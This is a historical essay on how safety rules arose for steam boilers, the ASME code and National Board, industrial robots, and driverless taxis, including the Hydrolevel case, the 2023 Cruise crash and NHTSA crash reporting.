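Experts disagreed about the cause. The boilers had been installed the previous autumn, although a union official called the whole plant a scrap house. An expert named Monnet found the boilers' metal unusually good, with no sign of overheating. Workers had shut down one boiler to repair a valve on its water supply, and Monnet thought they had reconnected it to the others too quickly. Another examiner, Whelon, blamed low water and a sudden rush of cold water.

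If Monnet was right, the yearly inspection that Ohio adopted would probably not have prevented the disaster, because the boilers were under a year old and the mistake took place within hours. The public still demanded inspection because Ohio's engineers had already been asking for it.

Supporters also claimed that Ohio had become a dumping ground for boilers that Indiana and other states no longer allowed, and that dealers covered them with tar or paint to make them look sound. Farm Collector repeats the claim but gives no count of such boilers, and the Canton boilers don't support it because they were new. The claim is still plausible, because the owner of a condemned boiler can recover some money only by selling it in a state with weaker rules. Each new state law therefore increases the pressure on its neighbours.

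The law's main sponsors came from the industry. W. C. Connelly built boilers in Columbus, and Isaac Harter Jr. worked for a large boilermaker in Barberton. The superintendent of Russell & Co., an engine builder in Massillon, also favoured inspection but warned that Ohio would need many inspectors, because an inspector had to climb inside each boiler and most boilers were free only at weekends. These firms already built or maintained boilers carefully, and a law would put the same costs on competitors who did not.

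### What the Ohio law covered

The legislature passed the Act on 31 May 1911, just over a year after the explosion, and it took effect on 1 January 1912. At least once a year, inspectors had to examine each boiler inside and out, and also while it was running. No owner could exceed the pressure on the inspector's certificate. A Board of Boiler Rules wrote the requirements for building, installing and operating boilers and examined anyone who wanted to be an inspector. The state paid each inspector $1,800 a year.

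The Act left out many boilers:

- railway locomotives, and boilers under federal jurisdiction
- portable boilers used on farms, in road, railway and bridge work, and in drilling for water, oil or gas
- boilers in cars, and fire engines brought in from other states for an emergency
- boilers below 15 psi with approved safety devices

The farm exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Threshing engines moved from field to field with little supervision, and those in France had a poor safety record. The exemption did reduce the number of inspectors Ohio needed, and it spared farmers, who had many votes.

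The Board's construction rules covered some machines that its inspectors did not check. From 1 July 1912, new boilers for traction engines, the steam tractors that hauled loads and drove threshing machines, had to have butt-strap joints. Makers could still finish lap-seam boilers already under way and sell those in stock, and farmers could keep running old lap-seam engines without inspection. Boilers shipped in from other states had to meet the same rules, which dealt with at least part of the dumping problem.

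The ban came seven years after Brockton and at least 14 years after engineers had published warnings about hidden cracks. Inspectors could not find these cracks. The ban made them less likely in new boilers, but existing boilers remained a risk until they wore out.

Explosions later fell, and the Ohio law may have helped. Farm Collector treats the fall as ample proof that the law worked, but gives no explosion rates for Ohio before and after 1912, and boilers elsewhere were also getting better.

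### Why the laws passed when they did

Both states legislated after a disaster close to home, but the number of deaths doesn't explain the timing.

| | Massachusetts | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier explosion that brought no such law at once | Brockton, March 1905: 58 dead | Rutland, 1903 |
| Last major explosion before the law | Lynn, December 1906: one reported death | Canton, May 1910: 15 to 17 dead |
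| Act passed | 1907 | 31 May 1911 |
| From last explosion to Act | Under 13 months | Just over 12 months |
| Next step | Rules published in 1908 | Act in force 1 January 1912 |

The Brockton explosion killed more than three times as many people as the one in Canton and was national news, but Ohio's legislators rejected two inspection bills after it. They changed their minds when the Canton explosion killed people in their own state. In Massachusetts, the explosion in Lynn finally moved the governor, though it killed very few people. After Brockton, people could still treat the explosion as a freak accident. Lynn mattered because it was another explosion of an insured boiler in a shoe factory, less than two years later.

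The proposals predated the disasters. Boilermakers had had a uniform specification since 1889, and in January 1903 a committee of their association put its case to the federal steamboat inspectors, as Meier reported in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (1903). Ohio's engineers already had bills that legislators could revive. The evidence for Massachusetts is thinner, since the bills on record date from 1907, after both explosions. But Massachusetts already had state boiler inspectors and some rules, such as the one on fusible plugs, so it was extending a system it already had.

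This explanation could easily be too neat, because historians write about the explosions that led to laws, and campaigns for inspection failed in many places. The Ohio case is the most convincing because the same proposal failed shortly before the explosion and passed shortly after it.

### Morewood Lake: an explosion under the new law

Three years after Massachusetts passed its Act, a boiler that a state inspector had approved exploded and killed 17 people. On 29 December 1910, the first day of the ice harvest, dozens of men were in and around the boiler house of the Morewood Lake Ice Company, near Pittsfield. The boiler ran the machinery that hauled ice out of the lake. Durwin writes in *Sagas of the Shire* that the explosion also injured 20.

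US Deadly Events' *1910 — Dec 29, Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company* reprints newspaper reports of the investigation. The boiler was second-hand, uninsured and built with lap seams, and it worked for only a few weeks each year. Franklin Forbush, the state inspector, had examined it on 10 March, after the previous harvest, and ordered changes. The owners said that they had followed all his directions. Forbush testified that they had disobeyed three:

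| Forbush's order | What he said the company did |
|---|---|
| Set the safety valve at 70 psi | Set it at 80 psi |
| Fit a two-inch valve | Fitted one of three and a half inches |
| Remove a fitting that narrowed the outlet pipe | Left it in place |

None of these three breaches seems to have been the main cause. The valve was only a day old and kept opening when the gauge showed 35 to 40 psi, so the engineer, William Dunn, concluded that it was faulty. Judge Charles Burke found at the inquest that rust had clogged the gauge, so the pressure was probably much higher than it showed and the valve had been working. But somebody had tightened the screw that held the valve shut. Two witnesses said Everett Lesure, one of the owners, had told Dunn to do it, which Lesure denied. According to figures put to an expert witness, Edward Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the valve stayed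 shut in tests after the explosion until the steam reached about 225 psi. Miller thought the shell should not carry more than 130 psi.

Burke blamed the tightened screw and the clogged gauge, and found that no unlawful act by any living person had contributed to the deaths. Dunn had died in the explosion. Before work that day, he had told his son the boiler was not fit to run.

Under the law, a qualified inspector had gone inside this boiler and set a pressure limit, just as one had at Brockton. The law did not require anyone to check that the owners had made the repairs before they lit the fire nine months later. Both owners admitted that they knew nothing about boilers. Miller added that idle boilers decay quickly, so a yearly examination just after the season was badly timed for an ice company.

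Pittsfield's aldermen criticised the inspectors the same afternoon. One said that if an engineer reported a weak boiler to the state, the inspectors told the owner, who often dismissed the engineer. If that was true, engineers, who knew most about a boiler's condition, had good reason to keep quiet, and an annual visit was a poor substitute for what they knew.

After Brockton, Massachusetts had taken about two years just to pass the Act. It now had a Board whose job was to write boiler rules, so the legislature did not have to start again. According to Durwin, the Board adopted stricter rules in 1911, partly in response to Burke's findings.

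## One code for all the states: ASME and the National Board, from 1911

American boilermakers had agreed on a uniform specification in 1889, and the new state laws gave them a stronger reason to want one. Michigan and other states followed Massachusetts and Ohio with rules of their own, and owners could not use a boiler that broke the rules of the state where it stood. Cook's history of boiler regulation in California, *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, describes how difficult and expensive the differing rules were for makers.

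Some cities had rules too. C. E. Gorton chaired the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, which campaigned for every state to adopt the same rules. In remarks that Brennan reprints, Gorton described seeing a boiler that carried 22 stamps.

A single rule would let a maker sell one design anywhere, but a limit on pressure could rule out some makers' existing products.

### The committee of 1911

Edward D. Meier, a boilermaker and ASME's president in 1911, proposed a national code. He ran the Heine Boiler Company and was active in the boilermakers' association, according to Invention & Technology. ASME formed its Boiler Code Committee that year, and Brennan lists eight people who worked on it.

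| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| John A. Stevens, chairman | Consulting engineer, formerly on the Massachusetts Board |
| William H. Boehm | Insurance engineer |
| H. C. Meinholz | Boiler manufacturer |
| Richard Hammond | Boiler manufacturer |
| Charles L. Huston | Iron and steel producer |
| Edward F. Miller | Professor |
| Rolla C. Carpenter | Professor |
| C. W. Obert | Mechanical engineer |

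Miller was the MIT expert who had testified about the Morewood Lake boiler. The others could speak for steelmakers, boiler makers and insurers. No one on the list represented the factories that used boilers or the engineers who tended them.

According to ASME, some engineers and company officials found the drafts too complicated or disliked regulation altogether, and some makers opposed the limits on pressure. Several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements from those for stationary boilers. The angriest critic was John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who worked in boiler manufacturing. In a 1914 letter, he protested against ASME's support for state control of boiler design and accused the society of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company and others. ASME's account gives no details that would help judge the charge. But a boilermaker had proposed the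 code and two more were helping to write it, so a competitor had some reason to worry.

### What the first edition required

ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914) became the first edition of the code in 1915. That edition had 114 small pages, compared with about three for the first Massachusetts rules. It covered the design, construction, inspection and testing of stationary boilers and set the maximum working pressure for each.

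The code required a factor of safety of 5 for new boilers, but even that margin could not guarantee safety against a hidden crack like the one at Brockton.

States agreed on rules for new boilers sooner than for old ones. Cook reproduces a 1921 comparison of the safety factors that different authorities required. The table below applies some of them to a boiler that should burst at 500 psi, and gives the highest pressure, in psi, that each state would have allowed.

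| | New boiler | Lap seam, up to 5 years old | Lap seam, over 20 years old | Lap seam, second-hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 100 | 111 | 111 | 91 |
| California | 100 | 111 | 91 | 91 |
| Massachusetts | 100 | 100 | 83 | 63 |

In Missouri and California, the owner of a fairly new lap-seam boiler could run it at a higher pressure than a new boiler built to the code, even though the lap seam was the more dangerous joint. The likely reason is cost, since a stricter safety factor would have forced owners to replace boilers they had already paid for or run them at lower pressure. Massachusetts was stricter with old boilers. It also still applied its own rules to new ones, although a former member of its Board had chaired the national committee.

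### How California made the code law

In 1913 the California legislature told its Industrial Accident Commission to write safety standards for 20 industries. The legislature passed only a broad statute and left the technical details to the Commission, an arrangement California copied from Wisconsin.

The Commission formed two advisory committees on boilers, in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which met in 1915 and 1916. They had a wider membership than ASME's committee. Boilermakers and the Hartford company sat on both, along with users such as Standard Oil and Southern California Edison, city officials, and unions of boilermakers, engineers and firemen. Public hearings in the autumn of 1916 led to few changes, and the orders took effect on 1 January 1917.

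Order 820 made ASME's 1914 edition part of the state's rules, and the Commission printed the whole text. The Commission made changes and additions only for boilers already installed. Cook records only one objection to using the code, from western makers who feared that eastern firms would take over the market. Instead, California's leading maker built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and sold them for 30% less. Wartime demand may explain much of the extra output, though it would not normally lower prices. Cook works for the state's pressure vessel unit and gives no underlying figures.

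California also made insurers' inspectors part of its own system. A boiler that an insurer inspected did not need a state inspection, but the insurer's inspector first had to pass an examination and obtain a certificate of competency from the state, and then had to report on the state's forms within 21 days. Insurers also had to report cancelled policies. This gave California a chance to find defective boilers that owners kept running after insurers dropped them, as owners had done in Britain.

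The 1917 orders exempted farm and railway boilers, but neither exemption appears in Cook's list for the first revision, in 1925. That revision also stopped reprinting the code. It declared the code part of the orders and told readers where to buy a special edition for $1.30 plus postage, so owners now had to pay to read this part of the law.

Federal agencies used the same method. A transport regulation incorporated ASME's *Code for Unfired Pressure Vessels*, which made a text written by volunteers binding on the public.

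### One inspector and one stamp

Even with a shared code, each state still decided who was qualified to inspect boilers, so one state had little reason to trust an inspector from another. In June 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, began planning an organisation to set the same qualifications everywhere. On 2 December Myers and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Cook counts eight states, six cities and one county as its first members. In 1921 Myers described the Board as the "enforcement body" of ASME's committee, with the aims of "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

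An inspector who passed the examination received a commission that member states could accept in place of their own tests. A maker built a boiler to the code, had a commissioned inspector examine it, and registered it with the Board for between 25 cents and $3, depending on the boiler's size. The maker also filed a data report, so officials in other states could find out how the boiler was built. ASME's own mark for code boilers was a clover leaf with a letter inside. According to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*, the letter was S for every vessel until October 1928, when ASME began using different letters for different sections of the code.

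By 1924 makers had registered 20,000 boilers, and 75 makers and 338 inspectors were taking part. In 1921 ASME had also given the Board a seat on the code committee, which Myers took, so the officials who enforced the rules had a say in writing them.

The National Board could examine inspectors but could not make a city hire enough of them. St. Louis was a founding member, but no city inspector ever looked at the tank that exploded there in 2017.

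### The last state

Seven states in Cook's 1921 comparison used the ASME code for new boilers: California, Missouri, New Jersey, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Some phased in their rules. The New York State Industrial Commission's *Rules for the construction, installation, inspection and maintenance of steam boilers* (1917) took effect partly in July 1917 and partly in January 1918. By the early 1980s, 46 states had adopted the code. South Carolina passed its first boiler law in 2005, 90 years after the code's publication.

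Over 30 years, 27 state legislators sponsored 20 bills for a boiler safety law, and the first 19 never left committee. The National Board blamed commercial users of pressure equipment, who opposed any new regulation, especially of pressure vessels, the closed tanks that hold pressure without making steam. Under the state senate's rules, one senator could hold up a bill. The Board also blamed the law's supporters, who had written letters and testified at hearings but, as far as it knew, had held no formal meeting with the users until 2004. Supporters had no accident figures to show legislators, because without a law nobody had to report accidents.

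The twentieth bill passed because its drafters dropped pressure vessels from it. They copied a recent Alabama law, and no interest group opposed the bill. The Senate had already approved it when a boiler explosion in Columbia killed Tommy Jarvis, a 47-year-old operator, on 30 March 2005. Jarvis's family attended hearings and called the governor, Mark Sanford, who had promised to resist excessive regulation and was reportedly considering a veto. Sanford let the bill become law on 18 May without signing it. Like the *Moselle* explosion in 1838, the Columbia explosion sped up a bill that one chamber had already passed.

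The drafters won that agreement by including exemptions. The Act exempts factory and power station boilers if someone files an inspection report on time. It exempts all pressure vessels, so it would not have covered a tank like the one in St. Louis. It also accepts the "most recent edition" of the ASME code as meeting the required engineering standards, which means South Carolina's legislators agreed in advance to rules that ASME's volunteers had not yet written. California had adopted one particular edition in 1917.

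### Whether the code reduced explosions

ASME's history of the code calls the safety record of equipment built to it "outstanding" but gives no figures. For the period before the code, ASME reports more than 2,000 explosions in the 1880s and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. That implies roughly 20 explosions per 10,000 boilers a year, which agrees with Fressoz's rate. Cook puts violent explosions in the early 1900s at 300 to 400 a year, with 400 to 500 deaths. These sources give no comparable rate for the 1920s or 1930s, so they don't show how much the danger fell after adoption.

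The Hartford company's records show that insured boilers improved. In November 1889 its inspectors condemned about 10 boilers for every 1,000 internal examinations. In 1920 they found 1,139 uninsurable in 393,900 examinations, or about 3 in every 1,000. But the code was only five years old and boilers last for decades, so much of that improvement must have had other causes. The figures leave out uninsured boilers, which were probably worse.

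Boilers were also changing for reasons unrelated to the law. Steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900. Water-tube boilers spread, and because they keep much of their water in narrow tubes, a burst tube releases far less energy than a burst shell. Brennan's timeline puts the first welded drum for a power boiler and the first X-ray examination of welded drums in the 1930s. A welded seam has no overlap or rivet holes, and X-rays finally let inspectors look for flaws inside the metal of new drums. The code helped to spread this technology by certifying welded drums in the same decade.

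Electricity probably helped reduce deaths too. A factory that bought power from a central station no longer needed a boiler to drive its machines, so fewer people worked beside one, and deaths would have fallen even if the remaining boilers had been no safer.

South Carolina can't serve as a comparison, even though it went without a law for so long, because without a law it also lacked accident reports. The code very probably helped, because it set a minimum strength for new boilers and banned weaker designs wherever a state adopted it. How much it helped is unknown.

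### Hydrolevel: when a committee member answers his own question

*Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990) describes how laws or large buyers can make a private standard compulsory. Whoever interprets the standard then has power over other firms. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court described how two members of an ASME subcommittee used that power.

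The dispute was about the low-water fuel cutoff, a safety device for heating boilers. ASME's rules required a cutoff that stopped the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades, with a share of over 70%. A newer company, Hydrolevel, sold a cutoff with a fixed probe. Water surges in a working boiler, so the level at the probe often dipped briefly, and Hydrolevel added a time delay to keep those dips from shutting off the burner.

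In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer, switched to Hydrolevel. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the heating-boiler rules. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive vice president of the Hartford company. That April the two men had dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago with Eugene Mitchell, M&M's head of sales, according to the Texas A&M University teaching case *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*. James then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and Hardin suggested changes. The letter went to ASME under Mitchell's name.

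ASME's staff followed their usual routine and passed the letter to Hardin, the subcommittee chairman. Calling the reply "unofficial" allowed him to write it without consulting the subcommittee. It was sent on ASME stationery, signed by a staff member. In it, Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would not fall to a dangerous level. This did not follow from the code, because if the installer set the probe high enough, the delay would run out before the water reached the limit.

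M&M's salesmen used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code. Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and complained to ASME in March 1972. ASME replied in June that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After the Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and decided that all its officials had acted properly. James's part became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975.

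Hydrolevel sued that year under antitrust law. Before the trial, it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) reports that M&M settled for $725,000 and the Hartford company for $75,000. ASME refused to settle because it had gained nothing from the scheme and thought it should not be held responsible for volunteers who had abused their positions.

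The Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three, although only five justices accepted the full reasoning. They relied on apparent authority, the rule that an organisation is liable for the acts of people it allows to appear to speak for it. The letter had hurt Hydrolevel because it carried ASME's reputation. ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved the conduct, but the majority thought that would reward an organisation for not knowing what its committees did. The dissenters objected that one dishonest answer could ruin a nonprofit body that received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code, while the firms that benefited paid far less.

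An appeals court found the trial court's $7.5 million damages award excessive. A second jury put Hydrolevel's loss at $1.1 million, which antitrust law tripled to $3.3 million. The final settlement, including legal fees, was $4.75 million according to the teaching case and $4.5 million according to Hoke.

Here the dominant firm gained from an interpretation that was too strict, which an outsider could easily have mistaken for caution. Critics often expect private standards to be too weak, because the writers have to satisfy the companies they regulate.

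Before the ruling, ASME adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in June 1976, the year after the lawsuit, and began publishing its answers to technical inquiries. After the ruling, it required at least five people to review each interpretation, up from two, and revised the conflict-of-interest policy in November 1982. Under the version in ASME's *Legal Implications of Standards and Certification Activities* (2017), volunteers must agree to the policy in writing before they serve. A member with a possible conflict must disclose it and stay out of the decision unless three-quarters of the committee vote by secret ballot to let them take part, or a higher body settles the question.

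Some people still suspect ASME's motives. In October 2025 HARDI (2025), a trade association of heating and cooling distributors, appealed against an ASME proposal and alleged that ASME's for-profit subsidiary gave ASME a commercial motive. HARDI's members also have money at stake, so their word alone is not enough evidence for the allegation.

ASME does not treat working for an affected company as a conflict of interest in itself. According to its policy, removing everyone with such a tie could upset the balance of interests that ASME plans when it appoints a committee.

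## Factory robots and driverless taxis: how earlier robots came under rules

American robot makers published their first safety standard in 1986, seven years after a robot killed a worker at a Ford plant. Forty years later, no federal safety rule deals specifically with factory robots. Mandatory crash reporting came much sooner for driverless taxis, and in 2023 California took one company's driverless cars off the road 22 days after a crash.

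### Robert Williams and the case against Litton

On 25 January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack where one-ton transfer vehicles fetched parts. One of them struck him from behind and crushed him. According to Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), the machine went on working and nobody found him for another 30 minutes. (The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, gives the date as 26 January.)

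Accounts differ on why Williams went in. The appeals court wrote that he was investigating a malfunction. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, write that workers thought the machine was too slow and that Williams went in to help speed up the work. Either way, he was within the machine's reach while it still had power.

His family sued Litton, whose Unit Handling Systems division had designed and built the storage system. They claimed it had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. In 1983 a jury deliberated for two and a half hours and awarded them $10 million.

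Litton settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. It said Ford had agreed to train its workers well and to keep them out of the storage area unless the machines' power was locked off. In 1989, almost 11 years after the death, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*. Under workers' compensation law, employers pay set benefits to injured workers and in return are generally immune from lawsuits over the injury. Ford would have had to pay Litton only if it had expressly agreed to cover such losses, and it had not.

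The machine's designer therefore faced the jury's award, while the company that controlled access to the machine did not. That gave robot makers a good reason to write down how customers should install and guard robots. The American standard appeared three years after the verdict, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

### From R15.06 to ISO 10218

The Robotic Industries Association, the trade body for American robot companies, published the R15.06 standard in 1986. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its own, ISO 10218, in 1992, and the United States adopted the international text in 2012. ISO issued the latest revision of ISO 10218 in 2025.

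ISO 10218 now has two parts (Posch 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and part 2 covers complete installations. The split is useful because much of the danger comes from what an installer adds. For example, a slow, light arm may be harmless until someone fits it with a blade.

Williams's death is famous as the first killing by a robot, but R15.06, one of the standards that resulted, probably would not have covered the machine that killed him. The standard was mainly for programmable arms, and the appeals court described a vehicle that moved through a storage rack.

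### Fences, interlocks and limits on force

An ordinary factory arm follows its program whatever is in its way, so the main protection is a fence that keeps people out of the space the arm can reach. The fence's gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate, and workers outside can press an emergency stop.

Technicians sometimes have to go inside with the power on, for example to teach the robot a new movement. The standard then limits the robot to 250 millimetres (about 10 inches) per second, slow enough for a person to step away. The technician also holds a switch that stops the robot if they let go or clench it in panic.

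These protections work only if people use them. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, went to repair a robot surrounded by a fence. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Posch writes that Urada hopped over it and accidentally started the arm, which crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to turn it off. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. Both men had bypassed the interlock, much as boiler attendants had disabled safety valves by weighting them down.

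Some newer robots share their space with people and have no fence. ISO published detailed limits for them in 2016 and moved them into the main standard in 2025. One method uses sensors to keep a minimum distance between robot and person:

S = 1.6 × (r + s) + v × r + b

S is the minimum distance in metres between the robot and a person, and 1.6 is the person's assumed walking speed in metres per second. The robot's speed is v, r is its reaction time, s is its stopping time, and b is how far it travels while braking. A robot moving at 1 metre per second might react in 0.1 seconds and stop in another 0.3, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes. In that time the person could walk 0.64 metres and the robot could travel 0.25, so they must stay at least 0.89 metres apart, plus allowances in the full formula for sensor error and outstretched arms. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second and brakes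 equally hard, the 0.89 metres falls to about 0.31. A robot can therefore keep working near people by slowing down as they approach.

The other main method allows contact but limits its force. The 2016 document suggested limiting the force of a robot pressing on someone's chest to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and allowing twice that for a brief bump.

A fence protects people even if the robot's software fails, as long as everyone stays outside it. Without a fence, safety depends on the sensors and the system that limits the robot's speed and force. Perlo and colleagues consider current robot regulations ill-suited to highly autonomous machines that keep learning. Walking robots need their own standards, partly because cutting the power can make them fall.

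### Forty-one deaths in 26 years

Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the federal census of deaths at work and found 41 between 1992 and 2017 that involved robots.

| Circumstance | Deaths | Share of the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was fixed in place | 34 | 83% |
| The robot struck the person while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
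| The workplace was in manufacturing | 32 | 78% |
| The employer had more than 100 workers | 29 | 71% |
| Someone was maintaining the robot | 24 | 59% |

The records describe the maintenance task in 17 of those 24 cases. In 12 of the 17, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. So a typical victim had gone in because something had stopped working properly, as Williams had, according to the appeals court.

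The number of deaths barely changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Worldwide, yearly installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, so deaths per robot probably fell. But the installation figures are not for the United States, and Layne gives no count of American robots or of hours worked near them, so these figures can't give an American death rate per robot or per hour of exposure.

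Even the number of deaths is uncertain. The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and read each case. The descriptions became longer from 2011, which makes later cases easier to find. EHS Today reported that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. A broader definition of a robot could explain the gap, and Layne notes that no precise definition exists.

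The earliest deaths were also easy to overlook. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, called the 1984 die-casting death the first publicly documented one in the country. Williams had died more than five years earlier, and a jury had already heard the case.

Injury reporting is another gap. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a study of severe injury reports that employers file with the federal government, recommends making the reports more structured and detailed. It also recommends sensors that can detect a single hand or finger, and measures to reduce finger amputations after contact.

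### Why no federal rule followed

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has no standard specifically for robots, partly because they kill so few workers compared with other machines that it would have had little reason to regulate them first. Machines of all kinds killed about 770 American workers a year, according to LexisNexis (2015), summarising a study of 1992 to 2010. The 41 robot deaths Layne counted average 1.6 a year, or about 0.2% of that number.

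Deaths from factory robots were also scattered. A robot arm normally kills one person, inside a plant, and the next death may come months later in another state. A boiler explosion, by contrast, could destroy a factory and kill dozens of people in one morning, and after the *Moselle* and Canton disasters the public demanded action within days. Bartrip's explanation of British inaction on boilers also applies to robots, since British boiler deaths were spread across many workplaces and mostly involved workers.

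General safety rules already covered robots, however. OSHA required employers to guard dangerous machines, and in 1989 it issued a general rule requiring them to cut off and lock a machine's power during maintenance. It can also cite an employer for a serious hazard that the industry recognises, and a voluntary standard such as R15.06 helps to show that recognition. Layne thinks that respecting the guarded area and shutting down the power completely would be the most effective way to prevent deaths from traditional robots. If so, the lack of a robot rule mattered less than whether employers followed the general ones. But the number of deaths did not fall in the 28 years after the 1989 rule, though robots became much more common.

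Finally, the industry had a standard, R15.06, before the government had shown much interest. Most of the deaths were at large employers, which could require their suppliers to meet it. The Manchester association had hoped that voluntary boiler inspection would remove the case for government inspection, and a voluntary robot standard could have had the same effect without anyone intending it.

The government and the industry still worked together when robots began to operate outside safety fences. In October 2017 OSHA, NIOSH and the Robotic Industries Association agreed to share expertise and identify research needs. NIOSH's director, John Howard, said that "little government guidance or policy exists" on bringing robots safely into workplaces. The agreement led to a research centre but not to a rule.

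### The Cruise crash

California began regulating self-driving cars before one had killed a pedestrian, just as France had regulated boilers before one had caused an accident there. Since 2014, any company that tests self-driving cars on California's roads has had to report every crash that injures someone or damages property. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

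Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 2 October 2023, a human driver in the city hit a woman crossing the street, then fled. The collision knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Local News Matters (2024) reports that the car did not detect her underneath and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

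Pulling over, usually sensible after a collision, added to the harm here because the car had lost track of the person it had just hit.

Cruise reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, but left out the dragging. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the agency can suspend permits immediately when there is an "unreasonable risk to public safety", and that a suspension has no set length. According to CBS News, the DMV's grounds included that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car, but it temporarily stopped all its operations.

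The criminal case took another year. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors put the charge on hold under a three-year agreement. California's utilities commission separately fined Cruise $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). These were small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permits did far more damage to the business. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

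### The federal crash-reporting order

An order that NHTSA first issued on 29 June 2021 required Cruise to report the crash. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). It already had the power to demand information about possible defects, so it could issue the order without a new law or safety standard.

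The order covers cars that drive themselves and cars whose automation helps a human driver. A crash counts if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The latest version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and relaxed several requirements.

| | Until June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
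|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Minor crash of a self-driving car | Report every one | Report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the car was alone or hit something |
| Month with nothing to report | Send a report confirming it | Send nothing |
| Crash involving two responsible companies | Both report | One report is normally enough |

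NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains the changes. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a serious crash. NHTSA expects the yearly paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

In late 2024, an adviser group on the presidential transition recommended scrapping the order, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025). Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep it but said the new version did little about companies that fail to report. Companies that break the order face civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs for three years from April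 2025, so it will lapse in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### How often robotaxis hurt people

The newest injury rates come from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service. They cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
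|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The Waymo figures count crashes regardless of fault. The human rates come from police records for the same cities, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

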